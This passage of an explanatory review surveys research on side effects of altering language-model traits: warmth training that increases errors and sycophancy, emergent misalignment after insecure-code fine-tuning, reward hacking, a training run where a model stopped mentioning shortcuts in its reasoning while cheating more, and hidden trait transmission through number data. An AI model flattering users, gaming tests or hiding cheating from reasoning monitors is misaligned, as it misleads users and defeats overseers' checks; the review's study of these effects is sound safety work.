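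The circle successfully predicted how a change in one value would affect others, even though it was based on correlations between people's ratings of values, and correlations between political attitudes were a poor guide to how a change in one would spread. The circle probably did better because Schwartz's theory also explains why the values conflict. Time spent getting ahead of other people is often time not spent helping them, so a person who wants more of one has a reason to want less of the other. Opinions on transport spending and veterans' health care may be correlated in surveys without either giving a person a reason to change the other.

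The prediction about values was also less demanding than those about hamsters and voles. It gave the direction of changes but not their size, and the researchers tested it in adults soon after a mild change, before there was much time for compensation or for other people to react. The hamster prediction was based on injecting a drug into one brain region of an adult, but it was tested in an animal that had lacked the receptor everywhere since conception. An equally hard test of the circle would involve raising one value strongly in young people and measuring all ten again after they had grown up.

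## What happens to a language model when one trait or value is changed?

Researchers can copy a language model exactly, alter one copy and put the same questions to both, which they can't do with a hamster or a student. The alteration is the weak point, because most of these experiments use fine-tuning, and the training examples nearly always teach more than the one trait the researchers had in mind.

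### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Companies increasingly train chatbots to sound friendly, and tend to assume that changing the style won't affect the substance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four smaller models from three other developers on the rewritten replies.

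To confirm that training made the models warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues compared how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after words such as "The stranger said". By this measure, warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its copy after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

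The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four accuracy tests. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

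Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted that making a model warmer would make it less accurate. People who want to seem warm often soften unwelcome truths, and a model that learns from human writing might learn the two habits together. If so, accuracy should fall most where a correct answer means contradicting the user or adding to their troubles. To test this, they added short personal statements or false beliefs to the same questions.

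| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To express a false belief, a user might ask for the capital of France and add, "I think the answer is London." Every model also answered each question without the false belief, so the researchers could distinguish agreement with the user from ignorance. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a false belief.

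The analogy with human tact was a good guide to the direction of the effect, but it left the details uncertain. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the gap between warm and original models, but a forecaster could easily have expected closeness to matter as much as sadness.

Standard tests would have missed nearly all of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contain slightly more errors. But correcting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

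To check whether fine-tuning of any kind would do the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

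### Fifteen values, one at a time

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, covered far more traits. They started with four public collections of paired answers in which a person or a model had marked the better answer in each pair. A language model listed the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and trained models to prefer that answer, even when the original rater had chosen the other.

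They did this with eight fairly small models. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the others had already been trained further as assistants. For most measurements, the researchers also instructed the trained model to express the value.

In the assistants, the instruction caused most of the change. When the researchers requested 6,360 texts on political topics from one assistant, Mistral-Instruct, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers before any change, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. The side effects in such models therefore come largely from the instruction.

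Some values rarely appeared in the models' answers even after training. Across all the models and both methods, with the usual training settings, empathy appeared in 71% of answers and justice in 50%, but violence appeared in 3% and engagement in 2%. Ong and colleagues require a clear effect on the target value before they look for side effects. Engagement showed no such effect, so a forecaster can learn little from its results about what more engagement would do.

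The table gives the values that most often accompanied the target in the assistants.

| Value that the researchers tried to raise | Other values most common in the answers |
|---|---|
| Creativity | Innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
| Honesty | Respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Justice | Fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
| Empathy | Understanding, inclusivity, respect, compassion |
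| Deception | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice |

Most of these accompanying values are closely related to the target, but targeting deception brought out its opposites. Deception wasn't among the five most common values in the assistants, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the assistants' earlier safety training took precedence. In the base models, which had no such training, deception became the most common value, though accuracy came second.

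These lists rank values by how often they appeared, not by how much they rose. Respect is in the top five for 12 of the 15 targets and understanding for 11, so both may be common in an assistant's writing about politics regardless of the target.

Arora and colleagues chose everyday values such as honesty and humour because they doubted that values from human questionnaires suit a chatbot. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had used such questionnaire values in *Unintended harms of value-aligned LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on values from Schwartz's circle, including benevolence and achievement, and examined how safe the resulting text was. Arora and colleagues report that their method, which combines training with an instruction, makes a model express the target value more strongly.

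To measure safety, Arora and colleagues counted how often each model refused requests for harmful material. Refusals became more common after they raised empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less common after they raised violence or deception. Someone could have guessed most of these effects from the names of the values alone. Creativity was the exception, because raising it made the models less safe than raising violence or deception did.

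Training on any of the 15 values made the models sound more human. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a personal history, and found that all the altered models expressed more empathy and more often validated the user's opinions and feelings. Raising open-mindedness in Mistral-Instruct produced more expressions of empathy and emotion than raising any other value, while raising humour led it to claim to have a physical body. The altered models all expressed desires less often than the original models, which had done so frequently.

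If 15 different changes all make a model more validating, the cause may be something they share, such as the style of the training examples or the instruction to display a value. Arora and colleagues compared the altered models with untouched ones. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs would serve as a control, as the cold models did in the warmth study, and show how much of the increase comes from the procedure alone.

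### Broad harm from narrow training

The side effects described so far are fairly close to the trait that researchers changed, but in *Training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a much narrower change spread much further. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

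Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. They call this emergent misalignment, "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

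Control models narrowed down the cause.

| Training examples | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | 20% of answers |
| Secure code in reply to similar requests | Nothing similar |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance to teach a class | Nothing similar |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Nothing similar |

The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards. Training on insecure code had no such effect when the user had asked for it, so Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

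Betley and colleagues found almost no broad misalignment in the less capable models they tested, but found it in about half of the answers from the newer GPT-4.1, so a trial on a weaker model would have been misleading. When they asked for answers in the format of Python, a programming language, misalignment became more common in every model trained on insecure code, and appeared in some that had seemed normal when they answered in plain prose.

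Stopping the training early would not have helped much, because at no stage had the model fully learned to write insecure code without its wider behaviour changing too. Betley and colleagues tested copies of an open model after every 10 steps of training. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their wider behaviour at around step 40. After that, the models trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to choose harmful answers while still improving at the coding task.

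The effect doesn't depend on a model's earlier training as an assistant either. A base model trained on the insecure code also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Because this model answered everything with code, the researchers had to embed their questions in a web program. It was sometimes hard to tell a harmful opinion from insecure code.

### One persona behind many answers

The leading explanation is that training altered a persona, a pattern of behaviour that holds across tasks and can be described in a few words. A model learns from its pretraining text to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. If writing like a malicious person is the easiest way for it to produce insecure code, training on such code will strengthen that whole pattern, which also shapes its answers about politics or money.

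Suppose a model writes either as a helper, who produces insecure code 2% of the time, or as a saboteur, who does so 90% of the time. If only the mix of the two changed, the model would have to write as the saboteur 89% of the time to produce insecure code 80% of the time. If that mix applied to every task, harmful answers to ordinary questions should be far more common than the 20% that Betley and colleagues found. So the model probably also learned a habit specific to code, or it writes as the saboteur mainly when a task looks like programming. The stronger effect in the Python format fits the second explanation.

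The persona explanation also accounts for why training did no harm when the users in the examples asked for insecure code. A helpful assistant would write such code for a teacher, so these examples don't push the model toward a different persona.

More direct evidence comes from inside the models. Betley and colleagues report that Wang's team used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features (*Persona features control emergent misalignment*, 2025). Training on insecure code strengthened a feature that the team labelled a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated questions. Other researchers changed the amount of misalignment by adding or subtracting certain directions in the activations, which suggests that such patterns help cause the behaviour.

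Wang's team also found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Later training on a fairly small number of harmless examples reduced it, even when the examples came from a different field. This would happen if the training repaired a single persona, whereas separate bad habits would probably need separate repairs.

Other characters spread in a similar way. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained in one field to be evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. The models kept their trained character when tested in other fields, such as health, careers and car maintenance, though the evil character came through more weakly than the other two.

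None of this explains why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would satisfy the training objective equally well. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous paper, cites a hypothesis from Soligo's team that training can reach a broadly bad persona more easily than a model that behaves badly on only one task.

The effects of training on bad behaviour don't always spread so widely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to consistently exploit loopholes in the tests used to grade their work, but became broadly misaligned only on some measures. A forecaster who relied on the persona explanation would have known what kind of harm to look for, but not whether it would appear.

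### Training a whole character

Developers also change traits on purpose through character training, in which they write a description of a character and train the model to fit it. *Side Effects of Character Training* scores 11 versions of one small model, each trained on a different character, on all 11 characters. In each comparison, a judge model reads two answers to a moral dilemma and picks the one that better fits a description. The method turns these choices into ratings, where a 400-point lead means a tenfold higher underlying score.

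The training usually worked. On average, each version gained 156 points on the trait it was trained for. The largest gain was 241, for sycophancy. Goodness gained only 15, perhaps because the original model had already been trained so much to be helpful, harmless and honest. Training on any other character, even a loving one, reduced goodness.

The largest surprise was that the sarcastic version gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. Their misalignment scores were about 2.2 and 1.9 times the original model's, respectively. The misaligned version also gained 52 points on sarcasm.

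The rating method gives more weight to judges that score highly on the trait being rated. This makes sense for kindness, but when the trait is misalignment, the most misaligned models have the most influence on what counts as misaligned. The paper acknowledges this weakness. It also used only one original model and one set of dilemmas.

When the researchers gave the original model the same descriptions as instructions, without training it, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. The judges read the instructed model's sarcasm as obvious irony and exaggeration. Most other instructions also lowered goodness less than training did. An instruction to be misaligned even raised goodness, because the model refused and the judges gave it credit for refusing.

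The researchers then combined training and instructions for three characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned). Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the answers were, but only 43% of the variation in how misaligned they were. Telling the misaligned version to be loving removed most of its bad behaviour, while telling the loving version to be sarcastic or misaligned hardly affected it. The instructions a model later receives can therefore affect how strongly a side effect of training shows up.

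Some traits spread in more orderly ways. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes models trained to avoid risk with money. In Google's Gemma models, this caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, and more weakly to decisions about saving lives or about another person's money. Alibaba's Qwen models acquired the trait much less readily, so a forecast based on Gemma would have overstated the effect in Qwen.

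### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Preventive steering is meant to keep a model from picking up a bad trait when a developer has to train it on flawed data. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the model's weights less toward producing it. The developer then removes the direction, and the model should show less of the trait than if it had been fine-tuned without steering.

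Earlier work had shown that preventive steering preserves a model's general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves safety. They trained three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), and applied the steering at 13 strengths, starting from zero. They measured how often each model carried out harmful requests from a standard set.

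| Model trained on hallucination data | Harmful requests carried out, no steering | With the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This side effect was welcome, and much larger than the effect on hallucination, the target trait. Even with the strongest steering, all three models still scored at least 70% for hallucination. Most of the gain in safety came at strengths that left hallucination above 96%, where a developer who measured only hallucination would have thought the method did almost nothing. General knowledge and the answers' coherence also barely changed.

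Stronger steering didn't always make the models safer. The share of harmful requests that the Llama model carried out fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at the maximum of 3. On a different test of unsafe requests, both Qwen models improved much less, and the larger one still complied with about 40% of them.

Steering against sycophancy reduced it further in two of the three models but had small and inconsistent effects on safety. In the Llama model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. In the larger Qwen model, scores did not change on one safety test, fell by 6 points on another and rose by 17 on the third. A forecast that steering would make a model safer would have been right on some tests and wrong on others.

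The large benefit of steering for hallucination may come mostly from preventing damage by the training data, rather than from adding new caution. Without steering, the Llama model carried out 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Each result also comes from a single training run.

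### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The penalty was meant to make the model less inclined to cheat.

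The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During this small run, which was not part of any released model, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

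Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 of them openly and 11 silently. If shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them in the solutions did, there would be 126 at the end. About 80 would be open, only a tenth fewer than before, and 46 would be silent, about four times as many.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the model's reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as much at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in cheating, which might have happened with training anyway.

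Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly. In the experiments with open models that exploited loopholes, some runs penalized models for writing too differently from the original model. Those models still learned to cheat, but wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly.

### Is the link in the data, the judge or the model?

All these experiments change a model with examples or instructions, and most use another model to score the result. The apparent link between warmth and error could therefore come from the examples, if the warm rewrites were slightly less accurate, or from the scoring model, if it marks friendly answers down. In the first case, better examples would remove the link. In the second, the link would be a scoring error and not a side effect of warmth. We should expect the link to reappear with each new method of raising warmth only if it comes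 from the changed model itself.

The judge probably doesn't explain the warmth results. The questions had clear right and wrong answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on a sample that included both warmer and colder models.

Arora and colleagues' lists of related values are more vulnerable to error, because the same kind of automatic labelling both selected the training examples and measured the result. If the labelling model tends to list "innovation" wherever it lists "creativity", the two will appear together even if training has affected only one. To check the labels, the researchers had three people judge each of 100 examples per value. On average, at least one of the three saw the labelled value in 77% of the examples.

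Empathy did far worse. For 62% of the examples labelled as empathetic, none of the three people ticked empathy. They agreed with one another more on these examples than on those for most other values, so their disagreement was with the label. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect some empathy from every chatbot and notice it only when there is more than usual. The "empathy" that training increased may not be what a user would call empathy, so a forecast about one may not apply to the other.

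Comparison with the cold models rules out fine-tuning itself and the conversation topics as the cause of the warm models' errors. It doesn't prove that the warm rewrites were as accurate as the cold ones. Ibrahim and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve every fact, but checked only 50 of its messages against the originals.

Their test with instructions is more informative on this point because it involved no new examples. When they told three of the original models to be warm, accuracy often fell, by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated false beliefs. The effect was smaller and less consistent than after training, but at least part of the link between warmth and error must already have been in the models, presumably learned from human writing.

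For insecure code, the answers alone can't explain the link, since the same code did no broad harm when users had asked for it. Training examples also don't need to contain anything visibly harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A developer who read through the numbers would not have found what carried the trait.

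The link between sarcasm and misalignment looks more like a product of the training. It appeared after character training but not when the model was instructed to be sarcastic, though both were judged the same way. So the judges don't treat all sarcasm as misaligned, and the original model doesn't become misaligned whenever it is sarcastic. The training examples may have taught a more hostile sarcasm than the instruction produced.

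A trait's name is not enough to predict what changing it will do. Warmth and empathy are close to synonyms, but when Ibrahim's and Arora's teams measured refusals with requests from the same collection, warmth training left refusals about the same, while raising empathy made them more common. The teams used different models, examples and training methods, and a forecaster would need to know about all three to say which result to expect.

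## Can a language model's internal states reveal the side effects in advance?

A model's internal states may be a better guide to the side effects of changing a trait than the trait's name is. Before altering a model, a researcher can record its activations while it writes honest and dishonest answers, or long and short ones, to learn how it represents each trait. In 2026, several teams tried to forecast side effects from such recordings. They also made the changes, hundreds in one case, so their forecasts can be compared with the results.

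### Steering 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues studied steering in three open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their 67 behaviours range from showing empathy to adding security checks to code. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, they found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting activations, but they compared prompts instead of answers. Each of about 50 prompts had two versions, one calling for the behaviour and one suppressing it. They worked at a layer near the middle of the model and scaled all the directions to the same length.

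Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, had a reliable effect on the behaviour they targeted. The team still measured how the remaining behaviours responded when it steered other behaviours.

For each direction, the model answered the 96 prompts at five strengths, four times at each, for a total of 1,920 answers. The judge model scored most behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating a behaviour's score to the strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. If the average score for giving examples rises in a straight line from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −0.02 to 0.02, the average slope is 0.4/0.04 = 10. The average slope is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured.

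Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects don't come from just any disturbance to the model.

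The weakest forecast, that something else will change, is therefore nearly always right. Forecasting the number of side effects is more useful because that number varies. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

### A few shared patterns

One pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in each model's matrix. A direction that raises initiative also tends to raise the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower brevity.

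To estimate how many patterns matter, Ong and colleagues used the participation ratio:

effective dimensions = (Σ*s*)² / Σ*s*²

where *s* is the amount of variation that each pattern carries. Two equal patterns give (1 + 1)²/(1 + 1) = 2. If one carries nine times as much as the other, the answer is 10²/82, or about 1.2. After an adjustment for behaviours that are easy to move in general, the three matrices had 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions. Shuffled versions had 23 to 26. As with the stiff and sloppy directions in models of cells and economies, a few combinations carry most of the effect.

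The judge probably didn't produce this pattern by itself, for instance by giving long answers higher marks on everything. When it scored ordinary answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation. Differences in answer length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the steering effects.

Knowing the main pattern is not enough to forecast particular side effects, because about half of the significant ones mostly remain after that pattern is removed. In the two Gemma models, effects on refusals and other safety behaviours fall largely outside the pattern, so a forecaster who knew only that a direction makes answers longer would miss many of the effects that developers worry about most.

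### What a similarity score has to miss

A common check before steering is to measure the cosine of the angle between two directions. If the direction for brevity points partly along the direction for rudeness, the check predicts that making the model briefer will also make it ruder.

The cosine, like any similarity measure, is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast whichever of the two behaviours the developer steers. Among the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases, as with thoroughness and admissions of uncertainty. Any symmetric score must get one of the two signs wrong in every such pair.

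That sets a fairly high limit on accuracy. If 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric score could still get 87% of the individual signs right. Cosine similarity falls well below this limit. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out when fitting the forecast, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so a forecaster couldn't have chosen it without first measuring the side effects.

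Directions that were more similar to a model's refusal direction didn't raise refusals more. Low similarity to the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that a direction won't affect the model's safeguards, though developers might rely on it for that.

### Following a push through the layers

Ong and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a method that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It has two parts, and they learned both from ordinary, unsteered answers. The first is a set of probes. Each probe is a formula that estimates the judge's score for one behaviour from the activations at a later layer. The second is a propagation map, *W*, which estimates the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for steering behaviour *i* and measuring behaviour *j* is

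forecast = (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*

where *vᵢ* is the steering direction, *rⱼ* is the probe, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose each layer has only two numbers, and the direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) while the direction for admitting uncertainty is (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, so cosine similarity predicts that steering along one will not affect the other. Now suppose the map turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). The thoroughness probe reads the first number and the uncertainty probe reads the second. Steering towards thoroughness then raises the uncertainty reading by 0.5, while steering towards admitting uncertainty lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5. The method can forecast opposite signs because the two calculations use different directions and different probes.

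Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours whose side effects they had left out when choosing the method's settings. They scored the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes behind them. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, and *n* items have no ties, it equals

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a forecaster ranks four behaviours 1, 2, 3, 4, from most raised to most lowered, and their true ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3. Each predicted rank is off by 1, so *ρ* = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. Because *ρ* compares only the order, a forecaster who overestimates the size of every effect tenfold can still score 1.

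For a newly steered behaviour, the propagation method scored 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. The matrices were repeatable enough to allow scores of about 0.83 to 0.91. The method ordered 58% to 62% of pairs of behaviours correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

A developer may care more about the direction of the largest effects. Among the tenth of cases where propagation predicted the most change, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Propagation's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that lack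 a working steering direction.

The method also missed about four-fifths of the largest effects. It predicted the right direction at least 90% of the time for the ones it flagged, but a developer can't tell beforehand which flagged effects will be large.

The method is even weaker at predicting the size of side effects. The affected behaviour alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, depending on the model, and the steered behaviour alone for 5% to 15%. Predicting large effects on the five behaviours that usually change most had a precision of 42% to 54%, compared with 25% to 34% for propagation. But those five were identified from a matrix of effects that had already been measured.

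The length of *Wv* roughly predicts which directions will have larger total side effects. The rank correlation between the two was 0.51 to 0.79. Part of this correlation arises because the team steered the more disruptive directions less strongly, and correcting for that lowers the range to 0.27 to 0.60.

### How much steering the forecast avoids

The propagation method learns from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers instead of 128,000 steered ones. It still requires some simulation, because somebody has to steer the model at least briefly to confirm the target effect.

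Using real activations instead of the map's estimates would hardly improve the forecasts. Ong and colleagues also steered the three models, recorded the activations at the later layer, and gave those to the same probes. The rank correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, compared with 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 when the map estimated the activations. Most of the error therefore lies in the probes, which were trained to detect behaviours in ordinary text and may be inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering produces. Probes refitted to measured side effects reached 0.65 to 0.70, but fitting them requires the steering that the forecast was meant to avoid.

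The forecasts are also of scores given by a judge model, and people might not describe the changes in the same way. A second judge model agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the first judge's scores, the researcher's ordering matched the judge's well enough to meet the team's standard on only four of 15 behaviours.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that measurements made beforehand helped to predict the side effects of altering single features, which an automatic tool finds in a model's activity. The evidence was stronger in some of the four settings than in others. In the small model GPT-2, the best predictor was how closely other features crowd around the altered one, but a different measure was useful in a larger Llama model. Forecasters may therefore need to retest their method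 on each new model.

### Training on one value at a time

Fine-tuning is harder to forecast because nobody chooses the direction in which the model changes. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of fine-tuning on a large scale. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and helping with legal but risky choices.

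They found enough existing preference data for 49 of the 66 values. For each of the 49, they trained four base models in two separate ways, on 5,000 example answers or on 4,000 pairs of answers with the better one marked, which produced 392 altered models. They then tested each altered model on all 66 values, using more than 11,000 situations in which two values recommend different actions.

Let *a* be the original model's average score for a value, from 0 to 1, and *a*′ the score after training on some other value. The generalisation score is

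*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so *G* = 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the original value, so *G* = −0.5. An earlier version of the formula divided by 1 − *a* in both cases. It would score a fall from 0.95 to 0.65 as −6 instead of about −0.32, and a few such cases could dominate the results.

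Training usually worked, with average target effects between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. The side effects were not much smaller. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preferences, the target effects averaged 0.33 and the side effects, ignoring sign, averaged 0.18.

### Persona vectors as forecasts

Liu and colleagues then asked which measure of similarity between two values best predicts *G*. One candidate compared the values' persona vectors, which are steering directions used here for prediction. For each vector, the base model itself writes the answers that support or oppose the value. If two values have similar vectors, the measure predicts that training on one will raise the other.

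Such a forecast assumes that the model already represents the value before training changes that value. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption. Directions extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Later training seems to strengthen or weaken traits whose directions already exist.

Another candidate method uses gradients, which show the direction in which training would first push the activations. Computing them doesn't require training the model.

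The best activation-based method reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with *G*, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. For roughly bell-shaped data, this means ordering about 65% and 52% of pairs correctly, respectively. Comparing the text of example answers did much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as using activations. So part of the improvement comes from using behaviour instead of definitions, and part from using the model's representation of that behaviour.

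Liu and colleagues could make their forecasts without the actual training data. When they computed persona vectors from the preference pairs they later used for training, the forecasts improved only slightly, and forecasts from gradients got worse. A developer could therefore make these forecasts before collecting a dataset. But they would describe the value in general, and two datasets meant to teach the same value may differ in ways that matter. Sarcasm taught by training, for example, differed from sarcasm produced by an instruction.

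The method roughly ranks values by how training on another value will affect them, but it doesn't predict how much they will change. It takes far less work than training 49 models, because the base model only has to write up to 1,000 answers on each side of each value, without any training. For the smaller models, the researchers used some trial steering to choose which layer to read, though the choice made little difference.

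Persona vectors also helped to predict whether a model would return to its trained values after an answer that violated them. Liu and colleagues trained versions of one model on 64 sets of six values each, then placed a violating answer in the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models trained on values with similar persona vectors were more likely to return to them, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear relation to the outcome. A developer adding a value to an existing set might therefore use persona vectors to get some indication of how reliably the model will keep to the whole set.

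Similarity between vectors is still a simplification. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that traits are better pictured as a map than as a set of sliders. In its experiments, paired traits undermined each other only if steering could readily change both. Traits that came naturally to the model acted as anchors. The side effects of raising a trait may therefore depend on the model's existing inclinations, which the angle between two vectors doesn't measure.

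### Why training looks more symmetric

The similarity between two persona vectors is the same in both directions, so, like steering, it cannot show that training on one trait affects another more than the reverse. To estimate how much this limits accuracy, Liu and colleagues made a symmetric version of each matrix of training effects and correlated it with the original. For example, if training on honesty raises tact by 0.4 and training on tact raises honesty by 0.2, a symmetric version made by averaging has 0.3 for both. The average correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any symmetric forecast.

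This ceiling is generous because the symmetric version is an average that includes the effects being predicted. Even if the effect of honesty on tact were unrelated to the effect of tact on honesty, the original and symmetric versions would have a correlation of about 0.7, because each effect makes up half of its own average. A figure of 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the effects in the two directions. For steering, a figure that Ong and colleagues publish but don't rely on implies a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3.

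The mathematics of training suggests a reason. Let *g*_A list how much value A would rise if each of the model's connection strengths increased slightly, and let *g*_B do the same for value B. A small training step towards A changes the connection strengths by *ηg*_A, where *η* is the size of the step. Its effect on B is then

change in B ≈ *η* (*g*_A · *g*_B)

Swapping A and B leaves the dot product unchanged, so a small step towards B affects A as much as a small step towards A affects B. For example, if *g*_A is (2, 1) and *g*_B is (1, −1), the product is 2 − 1 = 1 in either order. The effects of steering may not be symmetric, because the direction used to push a behaviour and the probe used to detect it are different lists of numbers.

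The symmetry in training is only approximate, because training takes many steps and moves the connection strengths away from those for which the two lists were correct. The training examples also differ from the test situations. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, and they used different models, behaviours and scores, so some of the contrast may come from how the teams measured the effects.

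Persona vectors reach 0.45, while a symmetric forecast could in principle reach 0.89. A better measure of similarity could therefore recover most of the missing accuracy without accounting for asymmetry.

### From a value to a particular dataset

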